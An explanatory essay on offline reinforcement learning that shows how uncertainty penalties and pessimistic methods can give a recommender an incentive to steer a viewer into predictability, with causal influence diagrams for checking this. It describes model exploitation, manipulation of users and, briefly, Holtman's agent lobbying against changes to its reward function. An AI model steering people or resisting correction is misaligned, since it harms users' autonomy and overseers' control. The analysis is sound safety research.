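# When an agent should prefer states its world model understands, and when that becomes manipulation

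## Why agents avoid what they cannot predict, and what changes when a person is involved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Some agents plan with a world model, which is learned and predicts what happens next, and the reward, after each action in each state. World models are wrong in places, and an agent that relies on one everywhere can fail badly, so designers often penalise the agent for entering situations that the model predicts poorly. This is sensible for a robot in an empty building. If the situation includes a person, however, the agent can also reduce the penalty by influencing that person until they become easier to predict.

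### A program that recommends videos

A program might recommend videos to one viewer, Maya, picking another whenever she finishes one. The *state* is the program's description of the situation. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a list of numbers computed from the videos she has already seen and her response to each. The *action* is the next video. The *reward* is a number the program receives afterwards, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none, or the time she spent watching. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training adjusts it.

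Training aims at the *return*, which adds up the rewards over time and counts later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and Maya clicks, then doesn't, then clicks again, the return over those three steps is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. With a long horizon, a recommendation that earns no reward today can still be worth making if it leaves Maya in a state where later recommendations earn more, and this causes much of the trouble that arises when a person is involved.

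The world model here is a model of Maya and viewers like her. Gao and colleagues fit one to a platform's logs and then train the policy on simulated viewers, because learning from scratch on real ones is expensive and impractical. This is offline reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded interactions, without new trials. The reason to work this way is stronger in medicine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that a half-trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals already have records of what physicians did.

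A policy can improve on the recorded behaviour only by doing something different from it. The model then has to predict the results of choices that nobody made, and Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent cannot check these predictions by trying the choices.

### Why the overrated options look best

Suppose the catalogue holds a hundred videos and Maya would actually click on each of them 10% of the time. In the logs, fifty of the videos have each been shown 10,000 times to viewers like her, so the model's estimates for those are very close to 10%. The other fifty have been shown five times each. By luck alone, about four of these will have drawn two or more clicks, so their estimated click rates will be 40% or higher. A policy that picks the highest estimate will almost certainly pick one of these lucky videos, and Maya's chance of clicking on it will still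 be 10%.

In this example, the model's errors average out to zero across the catalogue, so the upward bias comes entirely from choosing the video with the highest prediction. Underestimates do little to offset it, because the policy never shows the underrated videos. An agent that could keep experimenting would soon find that the lucky video was ordinary, but an offline agent keeps its overestimate because it gets no new data.

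The same thing happens in full-scale systems. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) traces the "gross value overestimation" of offline methods to a step that takes the maximum over all possible actions, including those absent from the data. In recommender systems, according to Gao and colleagues, this can inflate estimates of how much users like items that rarely appear in the logs. Researchers call the general problem model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) defines as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to reach high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. This requires no cunning from the agent. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that one cause of poor policies is that model training minimises prediction error while the agent maximises reward, and warns that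 exploited errors can lead to catastrophic failure.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. That is, for some policies π and π′, the expected return J(π) is higher than J(π′) in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that, for finite sets of states and actions, every imperfect model is exploitable once the range of available policies is rich enough. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or when either the model or reality ranks them all equal. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

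That theorem is less alarming than it sounds. It establishes that a misranked pair exists, which is compatible with the misranking being tiny and with training never landing on it. The paper's second result is more useful to a designer. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. Then the model and reality cannot contradict each other about two policies by more than ε each, so long as

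1/(1−γ) < √(ε/δ).

When δ is 0.001 and the horizon is 10 steps, any such contradiction is at most 0.1, out of a maximum return of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it can be as large as 10, out of a maximum of 100. Making the horizon ten times longer therefore makes this limit a hundred times larger, or ten times larger as a share of the maximum return.

These are worst cases, and results can be better in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns for an agent swinging up a simulated two-link arm, over ten test episodes for each of three training seeds. The paper suggests that this is probably because the agent predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. This was a single physics task, with a simulator available for the comparison. Checking a model of Maya the same way would require recommending things to her.

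### Support, pessimism and two sorts of uncertainty

Data support is the set of combinations of state and action that the recorded data cover well enough for us to trust the model's predictions. If the logs are full of football clips that people watched on weekday evenings, the model has support for recommending football on a Tuesday night. It has none for recommending opera, and perhaps none for recommending football at four in the morning, since the logs may not cover that time.

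Pessimism means valuing an option at a low estimate of its return when the data leave that return uncertain. One common method subtracts an uncertainty penalty, λ·u(s,a), from the reward, where u measures how unsure the model is about action a in state s and λ sets the penalty's weight. If u is the standard error of the click rate, it is about 0.22 for the earlier video with two clicks from five showings. With λ = 1 that video scores 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18, which still beats the well-tested videos at roughly 0.10. With λ = 2 it scores −0.04 and loses to them. The well-tested videos' scores barely change because their standard error is 0.003.

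So a stronger penalty is not always better. Levine and colleagues suspect that excessive pessimism is one of the bigger obstacles to good performance in offline learning, because it steers the agent away from anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Gao and colleagues found that pessimism in recommendation favours items that were already popular, because those are the items with data.

Deciding what u should measure is harder, because a model can be unsure for different reasons. Machine learning researchers usually distinguish at least two kinds of uncertainty, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to this distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data would remove it. When Maya has just subscribed and watched three videos, the model cannot tell whether she likes documentaries, but it will be able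 to after a month of viewing. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains however much data the model has. Suppose Maya watches a comedy on about half of Friday nights and a thriller on the other half, depending on her mood. After five years of Fridays, the model can estimate that proportion very precisely, but it still can't predict next Friday's choice better than chance.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) shows that adding a feature to the data can reduce aleatoric uncertainty while raising epistemic uncertainty. Suppose Maya watches comedies when her brother visits. If the program recorded his visits, some of her seemingly random choices would become predictable, but it would need data from enough Fridays with him and enough without him to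 learn the pattern. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. This matters more when the model describes a person, because a designer who treats Maya's moods as missing data is treating part of her character as a defect in the records.

### A floor stays put and a viewer does not

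A warehouse robot might have plenty of data on dry concrete and almost none on a wet ramp. The penalty for uncertainty lowers the score of any route over the ramp, so the robot takes a longer way round, which doesn't change the ramp.

Maya's recommender can have the very same objective, the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − λ·u(sₜ,aₜ) ].

Now sₜ describes Maya, and each video has some effect on the state that follows. The program can keep the penalties low by choosing videos it can already predict her response to, or by choosing videos that change her into someone it predicts better. Her tastes might drift towards those of the viewers most common in the logs, about whom the model has more data. She might also become more repetitive, so that her Friday choice, previously a coin toss, is always a thriller. The objective gives equal credit for a unit of penalty avoided in any of these ways.

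Suppose the penalty averages 0.3 per recommendation while her taste is broad and 0.05 once she watches a single genre. If narrowing her taste takes ten recommendations that each lose a click worth 1 unit of reward, the program gives up 10 units and then saves 0.25 per recommendation. Ignoring discounting, it breaks even after forty more recommendations. The program would therefore narrow her taste if it looked several hundred steps ahead, but not if it looked only five steps ahead.

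A similar worry arises even when the objective has no uncertainty penalty. Stuart Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that content-selection algorithms which maximise clicks will learn to make people more predictable in their clicking. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a related incentive for systems that optimise over long horizons to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A predictable user is not necessarily easy to satisfy, since a viewer who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but never clicks. In Russell's argument, predictability is useful because it leads to clicks, whereas an uncertainty penalty can reward it directly. Russell is also reasoning about what optimisation should produce, and he reports no measurements of any platform's users.

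*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the Lucas critique in economics as related to model exploitation. According to the critique, rules derived from an estimated model of the economy can fail when people adapt to those rules, because the adaptation makes the model's predictions less accurate. When people adapt to a recommender, its predictions may instead become more accurate, and then the operator can't tell from the prediction error that anything has gone wrong.

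Suppose that over three months the program's error in predicting Maya's clicks falls by half. The operator's chart would show the same decline for any of three causes. The first is caution, in which the program stopped offering the opera and foreign films it was unsure about, but Maya would still choose as she did before if given the whole catalogue. The second is learning, in which the program offered her some opera, she watched it, and the model now predicts a taste she had all along. The third is steering, which means changing a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, as opposed to learning to predict them as they are. In this case, after three months of thrillers, Maya has lost interest in the rest and would pass over the opera even if someone offered it.

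When a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective (Ashton and Franklin, 2022, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*). The interaction itself makes these hard to separate. In the loop that *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* describes, a user's choice both reveals something about her preferences and determines the program's reward for its last action.

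Real cases will also overlap. Learning requires the unfamiliar recommendations that caution rules out, so a designer who wants both has to trade one against the other. Caution can also turn into steering even when the objective doesn't reward it, because months of narrow recommendations may narrow a person's preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a recommender that changes its users' preferences without being designed to. Its algorithm assumes that preferences are fixed, but they shift in response to what it shows. Steering is therefore best identified by what happened to the person, with a separate check for whether the objective rewarded it.

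Some steering is welcome. One of the two authors, Ashton or Franklin, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe service that changed this taste would be doing that author a favour. Showing that influence changed someone's preferences is therefore not enough to show that it was manipulation.

Anyone designing or auditing such an agent is left with two questions. Can the agent act cautiously towards a person as they are, without also gaining from making that person easier to predict? And since prediction error can fall whether the agent is being cautious or making the person more predictable, what observation would tell the two apart?

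## Choosing a form of caution

Designers can make an offline agent cautious by discouraging unfamiliar actions or unfamiliar states. When the state describes a person, the choice of method greatly affects how much the agent gains by steering that person.

A simple check is to imagine two versions of Maya who click equally often. Broad Maya watches a bit of everything, while narrow Maya watches only thrillers, like thousands of other viewers in the logs. If a method scores narrow Maya's state higher, an agent that can turn broad Maya into narrow Maya gains by doing so.

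### Limits on actions

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both used the same algorithm and data, but one collected the data as it learned and the other only received a copy. The second agent did much worse in every trial because it overestimated the value of actions missing from the data.

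The paper's remedy is batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which limits the actions the agent considers. Like most of the methods below, it learns Q(s,a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A second network learns which actions are common in the data for each state. The agent draws n candidates from that network, adjusts each by at most a small amount Φ, and takes the one with the highest Q. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ roughly imitates the data. As both grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, which considers every action. Under BCQ, Maya's program would choose only among videos the platform has tended to show viewers in her position.

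That part of BCQ leaves states alone, but another part does not. BCQ trains two Q-networks and values the next state at

w·min(Q₁,Q₂) + (1−w)·max(Q₁,Q₂),

with more weight on the lower estimate. Suppose w is 0.75. A state that the networks value at 6 and 10 gets 7, while a state that both value at 8 gets 8, although the averages are equal. Fujimoto and colleagues intend this, since it pushes the policy towards states that the data contain. BCQ would therefore mildly favour narrow Maya if the networks agreed more about viewers like her. Setting w to 0.5 removes the effect, and with it some of the protection against overestimates.

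In the BCQ paper's experiments, BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. In one task, the data was 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. The paper also proves that a simplified version never does worse than the data-collecting policy, but only in environments where an action always has the same result. The proof doesn't cover interactions with people, who can respond differently to the same action.

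Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the values of unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. Their method, CQL, adds this term to the quantity that training minimises, averaged over the states in the data:

α·( average Q of actions the new policy π would take − average Q of actions in the data ).

In the simplest case, where the agent stores a separate value for every state and action, this amounts to subtracting α(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1) from the reward, where π_β is the policy that collected the data. Suppose that in some state the platform showed football 90% of the time and opera 10%. The average penalty in that state is 0.11α for a policy that always shows football, 9α for one that always shows opera, and zero for one that copies the platform's proportions.

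Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL very likely underestimates the policy's value at each recorded state. The required α shrinks as the amount of data grows. On many benchmark tasks, CQL earned two to five times the return of earlier methods.

CQL is not quite neutral between the two Mayas, even though it applies its charge only to actions, and only at recorded states. The value of a state includes the discounted charges that will follow from it, so the agent gains by reaching states where the logged choices already agree with its own. Suppose the old program showed narrow viewers almost nothing but thrillers and showed broad viewers a mixture. The charge for showing thrillers to narrow Maya is then close to zero. The best video for broad Maya might be one that the old program chose 5% of the time, and always choosing it would incur a charge of 19α. CQL here rewards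 the predictability of the old recommender, which can differ from the predictability of the viewer. An auditor can measure this effect by computing the average charge separately for different groups of viewers.

A recent successor, Kim and Oh's (2026) *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, moves even closer to the old behaviour. Its method learns from several recorded steps at once, which makes the estimates less pessimistic than CQL's and brings them nearer to the value of the policy that collected the data. In return, the method can guarantee performance at least as good as that policy's.

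### Penalties on model error

*MOPO* (2020) is the standard example of the uncertainty penalty. It trains the policy inside the learned model with the reward r − λu(s,a), and it comes with a guarantee:

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [ J(π) − 2λ·ε(π) ].

Here π̂ is the policy that training produces and J is the true expected return. The last term, ε(π), is the expected discounted sum of u over the states and actions that π visits in the model. The guarantee holds only if, at each step, λu is at least as large as the effect of the model's error on the return.

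If it is, the model's estimate of any policy's return is off by at most λ·ε(π). Subtracting a penalty of the same size gives a score that can't exceed the true return. The score can fall short of the true return by up to 2λ·ε(π), because the model's estimate may be too low even before the penalty is subtracted. Training picks the policy π̂ with the highest score, so the score of π̂ is at least J(π) − 2λ·ε(π) for any other policy π. The true return of π̂ is at least its score, so the same bound applies to it.

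Suppose λ is 1, and the agent can choose between a policy with a true return of 10 and an ε of 1, and another policy with a true return of 14 and an ε of 4. The first gives a guarantee of 8 and the second gives 6, so the agent will earn at least 8. If better data halved the second policy's ε, the guarantee would rise to 10.

In this bound, ε(π) depends on the states that the policy brings about. *MOPO* explains the result as a guarantee of doing as well as any policy that visits states with sufficiently small uncertainty. Turning broad Maya into narrow Maya is one way to visit such states. If the model accurately predicts that ten thrillers in a row will narrow her taste, u stays small throughout, and the guarantee applies equally to the policy that narrows it. J counts her clicks and has no term for the change in her taste.

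In practice, the condition on u is hard to meet. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate the model's true error without knowing the real environment, so a designer has to find an upper bound for it. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO's implementation relies on heuristics from an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. If all the models make the same mistake, a score based on their disagreement will be low and the guarantee will no longer hold. Another problem is which kind of uncertainty MOPO's practical score measures.

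*MOReL* (2020) replaces the sliding penalty with a cutoff. It classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, according to the model's accuracy. Any unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave, with a reward of −κ. In the practical version, as described in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair counts as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold.

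The penalty at HALT has to make stopping worse than continuing. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the construction but ends the run with no further reward. That deters an agent that expects positive rewards, but an agent that expects mostly negative rewards could prefer to stop.

If both versions of Maya are well inside known territory, MOReL scores them equally. Its agent gains nothing from making a known viewer better known, which is an advantage over MOPO, but it can still gain from keeping her where she is. According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), MOReL's guarantee depends partly on how soon a good policy would reach unknown territory, with later arrivals counting for less. Suppose broad Maya's curiosity gives her a 1% chance per recommendation of developing a taste the model has never seen, and narrow Maya's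 chance is 0.1%. With γ = 0.99, the discounted chance of reaching HALT is about 0.50 for broad Maya and 0.09 for narrow Maya. If the penalty for reaching HALT is equivalent to losing 100 clicks, narrowing her taste reduces the expected penalty by about 41 clicks. This kind of border is safest when it is far from anywhere the person is likely to go by herself.

### Methods that prefer familiar states

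Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained with CQL can still end up in unfamiliar states after deployment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to unreliable actions, chance, and disturbances such as wind or human interference. Typical offline training doesn't prepare the policy for such states, so its behaviour there is uncontrolled and can take the agent even further from the training data.

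One response is to change the values of the states themselves. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents PessORL, which adds a term to CQL that lowers the values of states missing from the data and raises the values of states in it. PessORL finds the missing states through disagreement in an ensemble, and it lowers the values most for those with high estimated values. The aim is an agent that is "attracted to the area where it is familiar". Narrow Maya's state scores higher under PessORL just because it resembles the logs.

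Li and colleagues prove that a strong enough weight on this term makes familiar states score higher, on average, than the unfamiliar states it targets. They also prove that the estimated values stay below the true ones everywhere, but only if the weight is small compared with CQL's α and the agent knows the true rewards and transitions exactly. With ordinary sampling error, the second result holds only for recorded states and actions, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar states, which are the reason for using the method.

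State deviation correction, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the agent to return to situations like those in its data. The method shifts a recorded state slightly with random noise, predicts where the policy would go from there, and penalises the distance between that prediction and the states that typically followed the original state in the data. A walking robot trained this way can recover from a push. If the state describes Maya, the shift might be a new interest in opera, and the policy would learn to choose videos that returned her to the path typical in the logs. This goes beyond preferring familiar viewers, because it trains the agent to undo a person's departures from the data.

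Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the method on performance grounds. They argue that mechanically returning to the data may be too conservative, since nothing shows that returning is the best action. Their alternative also considers the immediate reward.

SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues, favors good states when returning the agent. It weights each recorded transition from s to s′ by exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]), where V is the estimated value of a state. With α = 1, a transition that raised the value by 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that lowered it by 1. Mao and colleagues show that the same term also discourages unfamiliar actions. Without CQL, the value estimates of state deviation correction diverged during training, while those of SCAS stayed close to the true values.

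The main tests used D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets about 100. The table gives total scores from Mao and colleagues for twelve locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. One-step RL makes only one round of improvements to the recorded policy, and implicit Q-learning never evaluates actions outside the data.

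| Method | Locomotion total | AntMaze total | Runtime (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAS | 810.1 | 410.8 | 140 |
| One-step RL | 735.4 | 112.6 | 120 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 718.8 | 392.4 | 100 |
| State deviation correction | 714.6 | 289.2 | 420 |
| CQL | 708.9 | 218.0 | 250 |
| MOPO | 593.3 | 0.0 | 900 |

SCAS achieved this with the same settings for every dataset, whereas the settings for CQL, MOPO and state deviation correction were tuned. But its lead is uneven. It had the highest score on five of the twelve locomotion datasets, and the four Hopper datasets account for about 45 points of its 75-point lead over one-step RL. MOPO, last in both totals, beat it by 73.1 to 46.6 on one of the datasets for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within one. On the Hopper medium-replay dataset, state deviation correction scores 94.8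 in Mao and colleagues' table and 48.2 in Jiang and colleagues'.

Mao and colleagues also added random noise to the agents' actions during testing. SCAS outperformed CQL and state deviation correction at every noise level, and its score dropped less. In another test, they removed the part of the objective that directly maximises return. SCAS still performed well on most tasks, so returning to good familiar states was apparently enough to produce a decent policy.

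These are good reasons to use SCAS on a machine that has to keep its balance. The tests involved no people. Mao and colleagues say the method would need a different way of shifting states where the actions are separate options, as in a video catalogue. If applied to Maya, SCAS would pull her towards states that are both common in the logs and profitable.

### Why pessimism works when the data contain a good policy

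All these methods accept some loss in order to avoid a larger one. To see when the trade is worth making, let π* be a good policy, π̂ the policy that training selects, and Ĵ the score that training uses. Because π̂ has the highest score,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ].

The first bracket is how much the score underrates the good policy, and the second is how much it overrates the selected one. Without pessimism, the second bracket is the main problem, as it was with the lucky videos. Keeping it small would take good data on every policy that training might select.

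If the penalty is large enough, a pessimistic score never overestimates a policy's value. The second bracket is then zero or negative, and the loss depends only on how well the data cover π*. For MOPO, the loss is at most 2λ·ε(π*). A hospital whose records show many patients receiving one good treatment can learn that treatment safely, even with hardly any data on the alternatives.

Theorists often describe pessimism as planning for the worst case. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) defines the pessimistic objective as the best return under the least favourable model that fits the data, and cites a 2021 analysis by Jin and colleagues as a strict version. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares MOPO's penalty to VI-LCB, a theoretical algorithm that plans with a low estimate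 of each value.

The argument is much weaker when the data contain only mediocre policies. The good policy's ε is then large, so the bound guarantees little more than mediocre performance.

### Planning without pessimism

In a paper that first appeared in December 2025, Ni and colleagues question whether offline agents need explicit pessimism. In their first example, an agent has 100 plays to divide between two slot machines. The first machine pays out half the time. The data contain only plays of that machine, so the agent knows nothing about the second. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the agent always plays the first machine, however good the second is.

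Their alternative is a Bayesian agent that maximises its average return over the models that fit the data, using a policy that remembers what has happened since deployment. It can therefore try the second machine a few times and then settle on the better one. Suppose it tries the second machine ten times. If that machine pays 20% of the time, the agent loses 3 payouts on average during the trial. If it pays 80% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent gains 30 payouts.

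For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, an algorithm that trains 100 models and uses one for each imagined run. A run stops when the models' disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the data, but the agent still receives credit for the estimated value of what would have followed. Uncertainty therefore limits how far the agent imagines without reducing the reward.

The imagined runs often last between 64 and 512 steps, much longer than usual. After H steps, the estimate of all later rewards has weight γᴴ in the total, and overestimates mostly build up in that estimate. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200. When Ni and colleagues stopped runs sooner, at the level of disagreement that 90% of the data fall below, the average locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

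NEUBAY didn't beat the best pessimistic methods overall. It averaged 80.1 on D4RL locomotion against 83.6 for the leader, and 28.8 on AntMaze against 64.9. It set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. The breakdown by type of data is more useful to a designer:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
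| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Adding small penalties back to NEUBAY left its average locomotion score almost unchanged, while the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. On one Hopper dataset, however, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, which is common in this research but for a recommender would mean experimenting on users.

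The two Mayas score equally under NEUBAY's objective if they click equally often. The agent can even benefit from learning about broad Maya, because what it learns improves its later recommendations, but this means experimenting on her after deployment. Dropping the penalty also removes only the incentive to steer her that the penalty created. If the reward itself favours steering, as in Russell's argument about clicks, an agent that plans hundreds of steps ahead has plenty of time to benefit from it.

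*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the uncertainty penalty but keeps a different form of caution. Its method, PSPO, samples from ten models and gives more weight to those that agree with the current value estimates. It averages 91.2 on eighteen D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the next best method. PSPO consistently predicts higher returns than it achieves, so it is not pessimistic in the usual sense, but it still penalizes the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. Removing that penalty reduced the score on every dataset in the test, by 5% to 79%.

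PSPO's penalty raises the same concern as CQL's, since the agent can lower it by reaching states where the old behaviour already suits the agent. A "pessimism-free" method can therefore still lead the agent to prefer some states over others.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, presents a pessimistic method. It also trains an ensemble, but at each step it uses whichever model predicts the worst outcome. Disagreement then lowers a state's value, so an agent gains by moving to states where the models agree. On the twelve HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets that both papers use, PSPO scores higher on ten, usually by less than five points. Planning for the worst case seems to make little difference to scores on these tasks, in either direction.

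For systems that deal with people, collecting better logs is a practical alternative to a heavy penalty. Ni and colleagues' method compared best with its rivals where the data had moderate coverage, and worst where coverage was narrow. A platform that picked a small share of its recommendations at random from harmless options would collect broader data and could probably use a smaller penalty.

### When to prefer well-modelled states

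An agent can still be right to prefer well-modelled states, most clearly when a mistake would cause irreversible harm. A surgical robot that loses track of its position should return to a position where its model is reliable, even if a quicker route exists. Averaging over plausible models, as NEUBAY does, would be a poor choice there because good outcomes under most models can outweigh a small chance of disaster, and a single experiment could destroy the robot or kill the patient.

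The case for preferring familiar states is also stronger when the agent cannot ask its operator what to do. A drone hit by a sudden gust has no time to ask, so a familiar flight path is a sensible default. When there is time, the operator's answer can supply the missing data, and the agent would miss that chance by retreating to familiar states.

The last condition is that the agent reaches familiar states by moving itself, as the warehouse robot does when it avoids the wet ramp. A care robot that isn't sure when a resident will want lunch could instead reduce its uncertainty by serving lunch only at noon until she stops asking for it at other times. PessORL would credit both robots if they reached equally familiar states, because its state doesn't mark which parts describe the robot and which describe a person.

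Maya's recommender usually fails all three conditions. A dull film only wastes an evening, the program can ask her what she feels like watching, and much of the familiarity it could gain would come from changing her. A limit on actions is the better starting point for her, provided the designer also checks how the method affects the value of her state.

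## Checking whether the objective rewards changing the person

A designer can start this check before training by drawing a diagram of how the agent's choices affect its objective. If no path in the diagram passes through the person, the agent gains nothing by changing her. If one does, the designer has to calculate how much, if anything, the agent would gain.

### Tracing the path from action to objective

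The drawing is a causal influence diagram. Its arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the utility it maximises, and a circle for any other variable. An arrow from a variable into the square means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

For Maya's recommender with an uncertainty penalty, one chain of arrows is

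recommendations → Maya's habits → model uncertainty → penalty → objective.

Recommendations can also affect the model's uncertainty directly, without changing Maya's habits, because u(s,a) depends on the video as well as on the viewer. An agent that uses only this direct effect is being cautious in the ordinary sense. Maya's habits also affect her clicks, which count towards the objective whether or not the designer adds a penalty. Russell's argument about clicks concerns this effect of habits on clicks.

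The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Let the agent follow its best policy, and let U be its total utility. Now replace Maya's habits, X, with the habits she would have had under some other decision d, while leaving the recommendations and all their other effects as they were. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this replacement changes the expected utility:

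E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

This has to hold for every optimal policy, given what the agent knows when it decides. Nobody can make such a replacement in a real viewer, but a designer can make it in a simulator or a small calculation.

The graphical criterion is easier to apply. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to a utility. If the diagram is right and has no such path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. A path shows only that some choice of numbers would create it, so we still have to check whether the numbers that describe the real system do.

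The theorem covers a single decision, but it can still apply to a recommender that makes thousands. Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing a policy counts as one decision, so the square can represent the recommender's whole policy.

The path has to begin at the decision because an agent can only use influence it has. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that under an earlier definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The newer criterion excludes such cases. Controlling Maya's tastes from before she subscribed might be very valuable, but no recommendation can affect them.

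### When the diagram leaves the person out

A designer who draws the diagram from the program's code may leave out the person. The code has states, actions and rewards, and the state is often just a record of recent clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, illustrate the omission with two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. The recommender therefore has the same state for each of them. But Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to read it, and the recorded state doesn't include the reason.

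Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's interests. Earlier recommendations affect this variable, which affects the next state. The diagram then shows a path from the recommendations, through the user's interests, to the reward. The agent can get more reward by shifting Maya's interests even if it can't observe them and has no concept of them. It only needs to learn that certain sequences of videos lead to higher returns later.

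The designer also has to decide whether the diagram describes the real world or the agent's learned model. An offline agent trains inside its learned model, so only the arrows in that model shape its policy. If the model treats Maya's tastes as fixed, training cannot reward the agent for changing them, but most world models do include an arrow from the agent's actions to the person's tastes.

### Holtman's warning about uncertainty penalties

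The concern that an agent might change people to reduce its model's uncertainty dates back to at least 2020. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) considers an agent that runs a car factory and earns reward for its average output. The designer could subtract a penalty whenever the expected standard deviation of output is too high. The penalty gives the agent a reason to gather information and to avoid gambles that would raise average output but make it erratic. But according to Holtman, it also gives the agent an incentive "to pressure any humans in its environment to become more predictable".

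Suppose one of the factory's suppliers delivers late about one week in five. The agent could protect its output by keeping more parts in stock, or it could push the supplier into a rigid schedule with heavy fines. If both reduce the variation in output equally, the penalty is the same for both.

Holtman doesn't treat all such pressure as sinister, since road safety engineering also depends on signals that make drivers more predictable. The danger is that an agent might apply enough pressure to violate human freedom or dignity. People could weaken the penalty by using an input terminal to replace the agent's reward function. The design compensates the agent for the effect of any replacement, so the pressure doesn't extend to how people use the terminal.

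That remedy depends on someone noticing the problem, and the people under pressure may not be the ones with access to the terminal. Holtman's discussion of the penalty is also only two paragraphs of reasoning, and the paper's simulations test something else, whether an agent lobbies against changes to its reward function. Still, the reasoning follows directly from the diagram, because what people do affects the variation in output, and that variation affects the penalty. How far it carries over to a penalty like MOPO's depends on whether u measures only the model's ignorance or also people's natural variability.

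### A constructed example

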